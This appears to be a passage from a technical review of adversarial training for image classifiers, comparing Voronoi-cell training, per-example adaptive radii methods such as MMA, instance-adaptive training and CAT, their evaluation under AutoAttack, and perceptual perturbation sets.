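Euclidean cells overlap only at their boundaries, so the training objective never requires two labels for the same region. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, cells can overlap over larger regions. With only the examples a and b, the point (1.5, 5) is exactly 5 from both, because its largest coordinate difference from each is the vertical one. The points immediately to its left and right are also 5 from both, and moving slightly up or down changes both distances equally. A region around the point is therefore tied between a and b, and by definition belongs to both cells. On MNIST, every digit has some blank pixels, so a uniform grey image is exactly 0.5 from every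 digit in the ℓ∞ norm and belongs to every cell.

Cells adapt to the data. In the example, the cell of a extends one unit towards b and three towards c, which is further away, whereas a single radius would have to be small enough for the closest pair in the whole dataset. But cells adapt only to where other examples lie, which need not be where people would change the label. On MNIST, any point within 0.368 of a training digit in the ℓ∞ norm (half the class separation) is closer to that digit than to any training digit of another class. Voronoi training therefore requires the old label after every change of 0.3 per pixel, including the kind that led people to relabel digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues. Cells are worse than the customary balls in this respect because they also include larger changes.

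The third advantage matters most in practice, because a trainer may not know in advance how much robustness the data allow. Voronoi training removes the need to choose a radius, but it requires choosing a distance metric, and different norms give different cells. The attack used in training also has settings that can limit how far it moves an input.

### Searching for the worst point in a cell

The training objective is the one that Mądry and colleagues used, with the cell in place of the ball. To approximate its inner maximum, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell run this search for each example x in a batch:

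1. Find the ten nearest training examples in each of the other classes. With ten classes, this gives 90 examples.
2. Starting from x, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and propose a step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Check whether the step would end closer to any of the 90 examples than to x. If it would not, take the step and return to step 2 for the next gradient.
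4. If it would, stop, and keep the last point that passed the check.

They then update the weights using the points found, each with its original label.

**Stopping instead of projecting.** In the Euclidean norm, the search could project as PGD does, because the cells are convex and finding the nearest point of a cell is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. In other norms, cells may not be convex, which makes projection much harder. In the two-example ℓ∞ case, (1.5, 5) and (1.5, −5) both belong to the cell of a, but their midpoint is 1.5 from a and only 0.5 from b. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that stopping instead was fast and worked well.

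Stopping makes the attack weaker. Suppose the search starts at a in the four-example case and the gradient always points up and to the right, so that each step adds 0.3 to both coordinates. After three steps the search ends at (0.9, 0.9), because the next step would cross the wall at 1. A search with projection would slide up the wall to the corner at (1, 3), more than twice as far from a.

*Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) uses a method between these two to train on a simplified form of Voronoi cell. When a step leaves the region, a binary search along the straight line back to the training example finds the last point inside. In the example, this search ends at (1, 1). Choosing a step size is also harder than for a ball, because the distance to the wall depends on the direction. The paper uses a fifth of the distance from the training example to the furthest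 wall, which may be much too long for the nearest one.

None of the 90 examples come from the class of x, so the search region is larger than the true Voronoi cell. In the four-example case, this removes the boundary between a and e, so the attacker can move a left without limit, even past e.

This change does not affect the labels. Any point in the enlarged region of a is closer to a than to every blue example, so its nearest training example is a or another red one, and the true cells would also label it red. The enlarged regions of red examples overlap, but together they contain exactly the same points as the red Voronoi cells. An attack starting from one example can now also search the area around other examples in its class.

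Keeping only ten examples per class also enlarges the region and can make the labels wrong. If the search from a kept only the nearest blue example, b, the region would lack the wall halfway to c. The attacker could then move a to c, and the network would be trained to output red at the position of a blue example. These errors can occur only beyond half the distance from x to the nearest omitted example, because any closer point is nearer to x than to any omitted example.

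Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that very few examples contribute to a cell in practice. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021), however, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues warn that a cell in a high-dimensional dataset may have many neighbours, and that using only the nearest ones gives a region larger than the true cell. Their algorithm, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier, uses a short list of the nearest neighbours to explore and the full list for the calculations that affect the answer. A trainer could similarly check each finished adversarial example against the whole training set.

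On CIFAR-10, each example has 45,000 training images in other classes, so checking only the 90 on the short list cuts the work at each step by a factor of 500. Building the list takes more work because a direct search compares 3,072 values in each of the 45,000 images, or about 138 million values per example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell repeat this search at every training iteration. A trainer could instead build each list once and store it, unless training uses shifted or mirrored copies of the images, which have different neighbours.

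If the search takes at most T steps of length α, it ends within Tα of x. Tα is therefore the maximum radius whenever the cell's walls are further away than that, even though the method has no ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report neither T nor α, so it is unclear how often their attacks reached a wall.

### The 2019 results

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked each network with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small gradient steps from the unaltered input. At each radius they recorded the lower of the two accuracies, and they summarised the results as the normalised area under the accuracy curve:

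$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The score is the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the largest tested. A network that always predicts the same class scores 0.5 on the two plates of PLANES and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Ball training | Voronoi training |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
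| MNIST, ball radius 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, ball radius 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The PLANES scores are averages over 20 training runs of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Voronoi training does better at both codimensions, but the results do not fit the explanation that ball training fails because the balls cover too little. Between codimension 10 and codimension 500, the share of the radius-1 tube that radius-1 balls can cover falls from at most 29% to at most 0.7%, while the cells cover all of it in both cases. Yet both methods' scores drop by 0.07, so Voronoi training keeps the same 0.05 advantage. Something other than coverage must make high codimension harder for both methods.

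The test points lie at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 from the nearest training examples, so moving one straight off the plate by any distance takes it outside every ball of radius 1. The ball constraint guarantees nothing there, but the ball-trained network still scored 0.94 and 0.87, so much of its robustness came from how it generalised beyond the balls.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried ball training with more examples. They increased the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498, which put every point of the plates within 0.25 of an example. This helped at low codimension but made little difference at high codimension. They see this as further evidence that balls are inefficient, but the geometry suggests a weak attack or incomplete training. With examples this dense, balls of radius 1 cover the entire tube out to √(1 − 0.25²), or about 0.97, at any codimension.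 If training used that radius, the errors that remained at radii below 0.97 were inside the training balls, and training that succeeded throughout every ball would have eliminated them.

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared their Voronoi-trained network with a network of the same architecture that Mądry and colleagues had trained on perturbation balls of radius 0.3. The two were almost equally robust to perturbations of up to 0.3. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the ball-trained network.

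This comparison favours Voronoi training, because its regions are larger. In the ℓ∞ norm, each one contains the ball of radius 0.368 around its example, so the Voronoi network may have trained on perturbations that the other network did not. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also trained networks on balls of radius 0.4. After 100 epochs, the new network was much less robust than the original network at radii up to 0.3. After 150 epochs, the area score reached 0.76, which reduced Voronoi training's lead from 0.14 to 0.05. It was still somewhat less robust than the Voronoi network below 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 0.4.

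Ball training has since done better at a radius of 0.4. Shaeiri and colleagues extended a network from 0.3 to 0.4, where it kept 90% accuracy, nearly 14 points more than the Voronoi network kept under the 2019 attacks. Robustness at 0.4 therefore does not require Voronoi cells, although they may make it easier to reach without a second stage of training.

Both networks have an area score of 0.29 on CIFAR-10, but the Voronoi network is less accurate on unaltered images and more robust to large perturbations. Ball training at a larger radius makes the same trade-off, sometimes with a better result. Interpolating linearly between the accuracies that Shaeiri and colleagues measured at 0, 8, 16 and 32/255 gives area scores of about 0.31 for their network trained at 8/255, 0.38 for the one they extended to 16/255, and 0.24 for the one they extended to 32/255. These scores are not directly comparable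 with the 0.29 because they come from different networks and a different attack. However, they show that a moderate increase in the radius can raise the area score on CIFAR-10, which Voronoi training did not do.

### Weak attacks and few follow-ups

All the 2019 scores depend on FGSM and BIM, which is a serious weakness. Both attacks start from the unaltered image and follow the gradient, much like the search in Voronoi training. A network could learn to resist this kind of search while other points in the cell still fool it. The same attacks reduced the ball-trained MNIST network to 2.6%, but this does not rule out that possibility, because an attack that works on one network can fail on another whose gradients are misleading, like the MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.5.

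The paper predates AutoAttack, and nobody appears to have published a test of the Voronoi-trained networks under AutoAttack or a comparable attack. The true robust accuracy at radius 0.4 may therefore be lower than the reported 76.3%, by an unknown amount. Useful tests would include restarting PGD many times from random points in the ball and using attacks that need no gradients.

Later mentions mostly repeat the geometric argument. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) presents Voronoi cells as an alternative to balls because the cells do not intersect, and calls the expected gain in robustness intuitive. The abstract of Khoury's dissertation, *Geometric Sampling Theory, Triangulations, and Robust Machine Learning*, restates the result that adversarial training needs too many examples but does not mention Voronoi training.

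### The Voronoi-epsilon adversary

Cells can also be used to measure robustness. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) starts from a problem with measuring robustness on large balls. Once the radius reaches the distance between two examples with different labels, a classifier that labels both correctly counts as vulnerable at both, while one that gives them the same label can count as robust at one of them. A classifier can therefore score better by misclassifying unaltered data.

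A small radius avoids this, but then the test doesn't cover anything further away. Kim and colleagues cite an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) that fooled certifiably robust networks with perturbations that were large in an ℓp norm but hardly changed what the image showed.

Their solution is to restrict the attacker to the intersection of the ball and the cell:

$$R(\varepsilon; x) = \mathrm{Vor}(x) \cap B(x, \varepsilon).$$

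The Voronoi cells exclude ties, so each permitted point is strictly closer to x than to any other example, and the regions do not overlap at any radius. In the four-example case, a radius of 0.9 gives an ordinary ball around a. At a radius of 2.5, the region is a disc cut off one unit to the right of a and two units to the left. As the radius grows, the region approaches the full cell.

For any radius below half the smallest distance between two examples, every ball fits inside its cell, and the new measure equals the usual one. At larger radii, the cells restrict the attacker, so accuracy under the new measure is at least as high as under the usual one. Computing the new measure exactly can require every example in the dataset, so Kim and colleagues bound it using only the m nearest neighbours of each example. Ignoring the other neighbours makes the region too large and gives a lower bound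 on accuracy. Also limiting the radius to just under half the distance to the next neighbour gives an upper bound, because the ignored neighbours cannot affect the region at that radius. Both bounds require finding the worst point in each region, which remains as difficult as before.

Kim and colleagues then let the radius grow without limit and ask which classifier does best on the training data. They prove that it is the nearest-neighbour rule, provided that no input appears with two different labels:

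1. Every point the attacker may choose for x is strictly closer to x than to any other example.
2. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore gives that point the label of x, which is correct. Since this holds for every example and every radius, the rule scores 100%, and no classifier can do better.
3. Suppose another classifier also scores 100% at every radius. Each point in the cell of x is at some finite distance from x, so it becomes available to the attacker once the radius is large enough. The classifier must therefore give the label of x throughout the cell.
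4. Since this is true of every cell, the classifier agrees with the nearest-neighbour rule everywhere except at points that are tied between examples.

In the Euclidean norm, the ties occur only on the walls between cells, which have no volume. In the ℓ∞ norm, they can fill whole regions, where the theorem does not determine the best label.

A network that reached zero error throughout every Voronoi cell would be a nearest-neighbour classifier, apart from ties. Ball training at a small enough radius also trains the network to give nearest-neighbour labels, but only inside the balls. Kim and colleagues remark that many defences therefore unintentionally imitate the nearest-neighbour rule locally.

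The paper is purely theoretical. Its measure would also make results hard to compare across datasets, because adding examples shrinks the existing cells and leaves the attacker less room around each example. The theorem concerns only the data that define the cells, so it does not show that a nearest-neighbour classifier would do well on new images.

### What nearest-neighbour labels are worth

A test image falls in the cell of its nearest training example. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore the share of test images that fall in a cell with the right label.

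On MNIST this share is high. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports 97.5% validation accuracy for nearest neighbours on raw pixels with Euclidean distance. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) confirms an earlier error rate of 3.09%. Most of the remaining errors come from how the classifier measures distance. The same paper cites error rates of 2.3% when the comparison allows shifts of one pixel, and 0.52% with a distance that lets pixels shift independently and takes local gradients into account.

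These results do not carry over to ℓ∞ cells. The ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel that differs most. Any two training digits with different labels are between 0.737 and 1 apart, a narrow range for distinguishing near examples from far ones.

CIFAR-10 is much harder. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels classifies well under half of its test images correctly. Two photographs can be close because they share a background colour, and two photographs of the same dog can be far apart because it has moved. In *CIFAR-10*, Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016) first had to compress the images with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They used nearest neighbours only alongside a convolutional network, because the two methods did well on different classes.

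Most CIFAR-10 test images therefore lie in cells with the wrong label. A network that fitted every cell perfectly would misclassify them even without an attack. A Voronoi-trained network can do better than nearest neighbours on unaltered test images only if it has not fully met its training objective. This may happen because the attack stops early, or because the network cannot represent the cells' irregular boundaries.

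This problem would largely disappear with unlimited data. Cover and Hart showed that, under fairly general assumptions, the nearest neighbour error would then be at most twice the lowest possible error, so it would fall to zero for classes that never overlap. But the cells would become correct only because the examples became dense, and Voronoi training was meant to reduce the need for dense examples.

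Voronoi training also assigns labels to images that show nothing. Some cells, such as the cell of a, are unbounded. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 makes the cells finite, but they still contain most of the possible images, including random noise, and each of these gets the label of the closest photograph. This does little harm if the network never receives such images, although it may use up capacity. It also trains the network to be confident where there is no evidence for the label, whereas CCAT, the method of Stutz and colleagues, trains it to be uncertain there.

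A ball of the usual radius avoids most of these errors because it contains few natural images other than near-copies of its training example. The network can label the space between examples using the features it has learned, which on CIFAR-10 predict the label far better than pixel distance does. Replacing balls with cells prevents this, so it helps only where the nearest example reliably predicts the label. The nearest example always has the right label on the two plates and usually does on MNIST, at least in Euclidean distance. These are also the datasets on which Voronoi training improved the scores.

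## Setting a separate region for each input

A Voronoi cell depends on which examples are in the training set. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) instead use the whole data distribution to work out how far each input's label can extend without reducing accuracy.

### Labelling points outside the data

They consider two classes and call their ideal classifier the neighbourhood-preserving classifier. On the support of the distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur, it picks the more probable class, as the Bayes classifier does. At any other point, it gives the label of the nearest point in the support.

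Each input x in the support gets its own region,

$$V_x = \left\{x' : \|x' - x\| < \mathrm{dist}(x', O_x)\right\},$$

where O_x is the part of the support whose more probable class differs from that of x, plus any inputs for which the two classes are equally probable. V_x therefore contains the points closer to x than to anything with the other label. Voronoi training is its finite-sample relative. The search in the previous section, which ignored examples of the same class, covers exactly this region with the training examples in place of the support.

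Suppose the data form three clusters on a line: blue from 0 to 1, red from 2 to 3, and blue again from 9 to 10. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier changes from blue to red at 1.5 and back to blue at 6. If all the balls have the same radius, it can be at most 0.5 before balls of different colours overlap.

| Input | Class | V_x | Ball of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | everything below 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
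| 2 | red | 1.5 to 5.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 3 | red | 2 to 6 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 9 | blue | everything above 6 | 8.5 to 9.5 |

The input at 9 could have a radius of 3, but a ball of that size around the input at 2 would cover the whole blue cluster on the left.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier is as accurate over the regions V_x as the Bayes classifier is on unaltered inputs, which is the best possible accuracy. This is because, as with the nearest-neighbour rule on Voronoi cells, the point in the support nearest to any point of V_x has the same label as x, so no attack inside V_x can change the answer.

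They also state that no classifier can match this accuracy over regions that are strictly larger for every input, which is too strong as worded. In the example, let each input's region contain every point that the neighbourhood-preserving classifier gives the same label as that input. The region of the input at 0 then contains all points below 1.5 and all points above 6, while its V_x stops at 1. Every other region grows too, and accuracy stays at 100%. It is still true that a classifier that is correct throughout every V_x must agree with the neighbourhood-preserving one except at ties, because every other point lies in some V_x. Moving a boundary away from one class would make the classifier wrong on part of a region that belongs to the other.

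### Why the number of neighbours must grow

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a point by majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. For its ordinary accuracy to approach the best possible as the number of training examples n grows, k must grow without limit while k/n goes to zero.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a method neighbourhood consistent if its accuracy over smaller regions also approaches the best possible, for every κ below 1. The smaller region around x contains the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to O_x. With κ = 0.5, the region of the input at 9 runs from 7 to 15. They prove that k-nearest neighbours is neighbourhood consistent only if k grows faster than log n, and that this is sufficient if k/n also goes to zero.

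In the counterexample for slower growth, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at x is labelled blue with probability x. The right answer is blue above 0.5, but around 0.7 about 30% of the labels are red, so a vote among 11 neighbours there is wrong 7.8% of the time. These errors reduce ordinary accuracy only when a test input lands where the vote is wrong, but an attacker can search the whole region for such a place.

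A rough calculation shows why log n is the threshold. A wrong vote has a probability of about e^(−ak), where a is smaller when the labels are noisier, and the region contains a number of separate groups of neighbours proportional to n/k. The attacker can therefore expect to find a number of wrong votes proportional to

$$\frac{n}{k}\,e^{-ak}, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad \frac{n^{\,1-ac}}{c\log n}\quad\text{if } k = c\log n.$$

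This grows with n whenever ac is below 1. Since a falls to zero near 0.5, some inputs meet that condition whatever c is. If k grows faster than log n, the exponential eventually outweighs n for every a above zero.

The result is asymptotic and gives no sufficient sample size. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ran a small experiment with kernel classifiers, in which every training example votes with a weight that falls with distance. The data were artificial, made of overlapping circles with 20% of the labels flipped. With an exponential kernel, which meets the conditions of their theory, accuracy over the regions rose towards the ceiling of 80%, more slowly for larger κ. With a polynomial kernel, which does not meet them, ordinary accuracy also seemed to converge, but robustness did not. Each measurement used three trials of only 20 test points. They could approximate V_x because they had designed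 the distribution, but they say that V_x is not computable in practice.

### Taking the radius from the examples

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, also argue that the distribution should determine which label changes count as errors. An earlier workshop version, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), shows how much can depend on the choice of a single radius. If at most 1% of inputs lie within a distance r of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack at radius r makes at most one percentage point more ordinary errors than the Bayes classifier. But Chowdhury and Urner construct a distribution on which a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

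A radius that is safe for every input can still require too little robustness around some of them. In one example, four equally likely points lie in the plane. The two on the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), have different labels, which limits a common radius to 0.1. The two on the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal at radius 0.1, although it passes within 0.1 of the lower right point and a different boundary could stay 0.55 away from that point.

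Their adaptive robust loss counts an error if the classifier mislabels x, or if its label changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier's label is constant. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, they estimate the ball's radius from the training set as

$$\varepsilon(x) = c \cdot \rho(x),$$

where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap. For two such examples a distance s apart, neither ρ can exceed s, so the two radii add up to at most s. In the four-point case, c = ½ gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

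Chowdhury and Urner suggest training on random points from these balls. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches zero error if each input has only one possible label. The number of examples in the theorem contains the factor (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of dimensions and an acceptably small share of the inputs lies within distance r of the boundary. Even with ten dimensions and r = 0.1, this factor is about 6 × 10¹⁹.

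On standard image datasets, the rule gives very large radii. On CIFAR-10, c = ½ gives every image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 27/255 (half the class separation), which is more than the 25/255 at which the label people give an image can change. For the closest pair to have a radius of 8/255, c would have to be about 0.15, and the data do not determine that choice.

### Max-margin adversarial training

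Methods for neural networks usually take the radius from the network itself. An example's input margin is the distance from the example to the network's decision boundary (as opposed to the gap between class scores, which earlier sections called the margin). Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use an estimate of this distance as the radius. For each correctly classified example in a batch:

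1. Run PGD at the radius stored for the example.
2. On the line from the example through the resulting point, search by repeated halving for the place where the correct class loses its lead. If PGD succeeded, this place is closer to the example; if it failed, search further out.
3. Store the distance to that place as the new radius. If it is below a cap, train on the point there with the original label.

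Misclassified examples get ordinary training. The loss also includes the unaltered examples, because without them the loss became so flat near the data that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

Lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away from the example. Ding and colleagues show that training at a fixed radius may not move the boundary away if the radius exceeds the input margin. Training then lowers the loss at a point already beyond the boundary, and the boundary can move either way. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, they measured the input margins of 500 training images after training. With PGD training at a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for max-margin training.

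For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, they counted an image as robust only if it withstood 320 PGD attacks, most of them built on other networks.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| TRADES, 0.031 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Max-margin, cap 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
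| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

With a cap of 32/255, max-margin training gains almost seven points at 16/255 over PGD training at 8/255, but loses three at 4/255. TRADES has similar clean accuracy to max-margin training, does better at radii up to 12/255, and is less than one point behind at 16/255. Most of the gain at larger radii therefore does not require a separate radius for each image.

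The main practical advantage is that the cap needs little tuning. PGD training at 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy, while max-margin training still worked with a higher cap because most images never reached it. Gradually raising the radius for all images also made PGD training work at 24/255, but with only 58.4% clean accuracy.

### Instance-adaptive training

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) aims to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The method updates each image's radius once per epoch, starting by choosing a candidate radius. If the network withstands PGD at one fixed step above the current radius, the candidate is that larger radius. If it withstands PGD only at the current radius, the candidate is the current radius, and otherwise it is one step smaller. The new radius is a weighted average of the current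 radius and the candidate, which smooths out sudden changes.

Compared with PGD training at 8/255, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at that radius from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 gained 8.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.8 under attack. A larger network on CIFAR-10 improved from 86.9% to 91.3% clean and from 44.8% to 46.5% under attack. But its accuracy against attacks built on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%.

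The cost at large radii is clearest on ImageNet, where the comparison is with a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed radius of 16/255:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive radius | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

The adaptive network is better up to 8/255 and 13 points worse at 16/255. Training at a smaller fixed radius would probably also raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Balaji and colleagues compared their method with fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that it gave a better trade-off than any of them. Their ImageNet table has only one fixed radius, so it doesn't show whether this is also true on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks also had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class,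 so these scores are not comparable with the CIFAR ones.

### Changing the label along with the radius

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts each example's radius at zero. Each time the method processes an example, it attacks at the stored radius plus 0.005. It stores the larger radius if the attack fails and keeps the old one if the attack succeeds. The radius is capped at 8/255, which it reaches after seven failed attacks.

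The method, customized adversarial training, also softens the label as the radius grows:

$$\tilde{y} = (1 - 10\,\varepsilon_i)\,y + 10\,\varepsilon_i\,u,$$

where ε_i is the example's radius and u is a random probability distribution over the classes. At the cap, the correct class has an average target probability of about 72%. CCAT, the method of Stutz and colleagues, also lowers the target confidence, but according to how far the particular perturbation moves the image.

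Cheng and colleagues report 93.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 52.7% for ordinary adversarial training. They also report higher accuracy than adversarial training and TRADES at every test radius up to 0.07 (about 18/255).

In their ablation, using separate radii with the original labels did not give significantly better robust accuracy than adversarial training. Softened labels alone didn't help much either, and only the combination produced the large gain.

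### Weighting small margins, and radii for whole classes

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how a single update of adversarial training moves the decision boundary relative to each image in the batch. They tested two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robust accuracy and one with 42%. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with input margins below 8/255 in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update used those same images.

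Max-margin training gives every input margin below the cap the same weight in its basic objective. Xu and colleagues instead give each image a cost that depends on its input margin M:

$$h(M) = \tfrac{1}{a}\,e^{-aM} \ \text{ below a cutoff, and zero above it.}$$

The benefit of a small increase in an image's margin M is proportional to e^(−aM), so an image whose margin is smaller by 1/a counts about 2.7 times as much. This weighting favours the most vulnerable images when an update has to move the boundary towards some images and away from others. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences at several radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

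More recently, *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets the radius by class for datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Its theory gives the class radii that leave a linear classifier on Gaussian features unbiased.

A one-dimensional example shows why the radii should differ between classes. Suppose a common class with 90% of the data has mean 3, a rare class has mean −3, and both have standard deviation 1. If an attacker can move any input by up to 0.5, the threshold with the fewest errors under attack is −0.44, which favours the common class. Raising the rare class's radius to about 1.64 while keeping the common class's at 0.5 moves the threshold to zero. Setting radii by class in this way corrects for the imbalance in the data, but it gives clear and ambiguous images in the same class the same radius.

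### When a weak network sets its own radius

V_x and the radii of Chowdhury and Urner depend only on the data. An input margin also depends on the network, so an image can get a small radius either because it is ambiguous or because the network has not yet learned to classify it robustly. Setting radii from margins therefore means training for the least robustness on the images where the network is least robust.

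Balaji and colleagues found that the radii shrink rapidly at the start of training, because a network with random weights fails on most images. They therefore train at a fixed radius for the first few epochs, usually ten on CIFAR. Without this warm-up, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.6%, but its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 41.2% to 38.1%.

A small radius can grow again during training, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises, even after the attack fails. Training at a small radius can therefore push the decision boundary outwards until the image passes the test for a larger radius. But updates for other images can push the boundary back, as Xu and colleagues observed. Fixed-radius training does not solve this either, since it left more images with tiny input margins in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

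There is some evidence that the radii reflect the images as well as the network. Balaji and colleagues show that many images with small radii look ambiguous and turn into another class when perturbed by 16/255, while images with large radii keep their appearance. They judged this by eye and did not compare the radii with labels from a group of people.

An attack that misses adversarial examples causes the opposite error. The shortest successful perturbation it finds can be longer than the true input margin, and the two methods that raise the radius after a failed attack will do so even if the ball contains an adversarial example. If the network learns to mislead the attack, the radii grow as though the network had become more robust.

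### Scores under other attacks

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested the max-margin network with the cap of 32/255. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 41.4%, compared with the 47.2% that Ding and colleagues had reported. The fixed-radius network of Mądry and colleagues reached 44.0% and also has higher clean accuracy.

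The choice of loss accounts for most of the drop. The max-margin network had 50.1% accuracy against AutoAttack's version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, but 41.7% against the version that targets each of the other nine classes in turn, using the differences between class scores. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.8% and 44.3% against the same two attacks. The max-margin scores at 16/255 and above come from PGD attacks alone, so max-margin training's lead over PGD training there may also be overstated.

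The max-margin network compares better on MNIST, where it kept 91.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.3, against 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Ding and colleagues' network scored 66.1%, almost exactly as they had reported, but two networks from standard adversarial training scored 67.7% and 69.2%.

AutoAttack has since become the usual test for margin-maximising methods, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses it to compare two of them. Customized adversarial training came out a month before AutoAttack, and its scores need more caution. The version with 73.4% accuracy under PGD had only 61.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the differences between class scores. Cheng and colleagues raised the Carlini–Wagner figure to 71.7% by adding a similar term to the training loss, but this may not protect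 against other attacks. Both 73.4% and 71.7% are well above the best AutoAttack score on the RobustBench leaderboard in late 2020.

Cheng and colleagues checked for misleading gradients. Increasing PGD from 10 to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, and attacks generated on an ordinary network succeeded no more often than they did against other defences. But if the loss used by the attack is the problem, taking more steps with it does not help. They also note that accuracy hardly falls as the test radius grows, which may mean that the attack fails to use the larger ball. Bilateral adversarial training, an earlier method that also alters the training labels, had a reported accuracy of 58.6% at 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced it to 29.4%.

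## Perceptual, learned and textual perturbation sets

Adaptive radii change the size of the ball around each input but not its shape, so the ball still allows equally large changes in every direction. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, raising every pixel by 0.16 brightens the image slightly and has an ℓ2 length of 28 × 0.16, or about 4.5. Switching 20 pixels between black and white has almost the same length, √20, and in the example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. Any ℓ2 ball small enough to exclude the edit that changes the digit also excludes the harmless brightness shift.

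The ℓ∞ norm separates these two changes, at 0.16 and 1, but it fails on others. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. The photograph still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into an image of another class.

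### Measuring distance inside a network

LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training uses as a penalty, can also define the perturbation set itself. This is the idea behind perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, introduced. To compute the distance, they pass an image through a network, scale the outputs at each position of each layer to length one, divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and join everything into one long vector φ(x). The perturbation set is

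$$\{x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The vector φ can come from the network being trained or from a separate, fixed network. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the fixed network.

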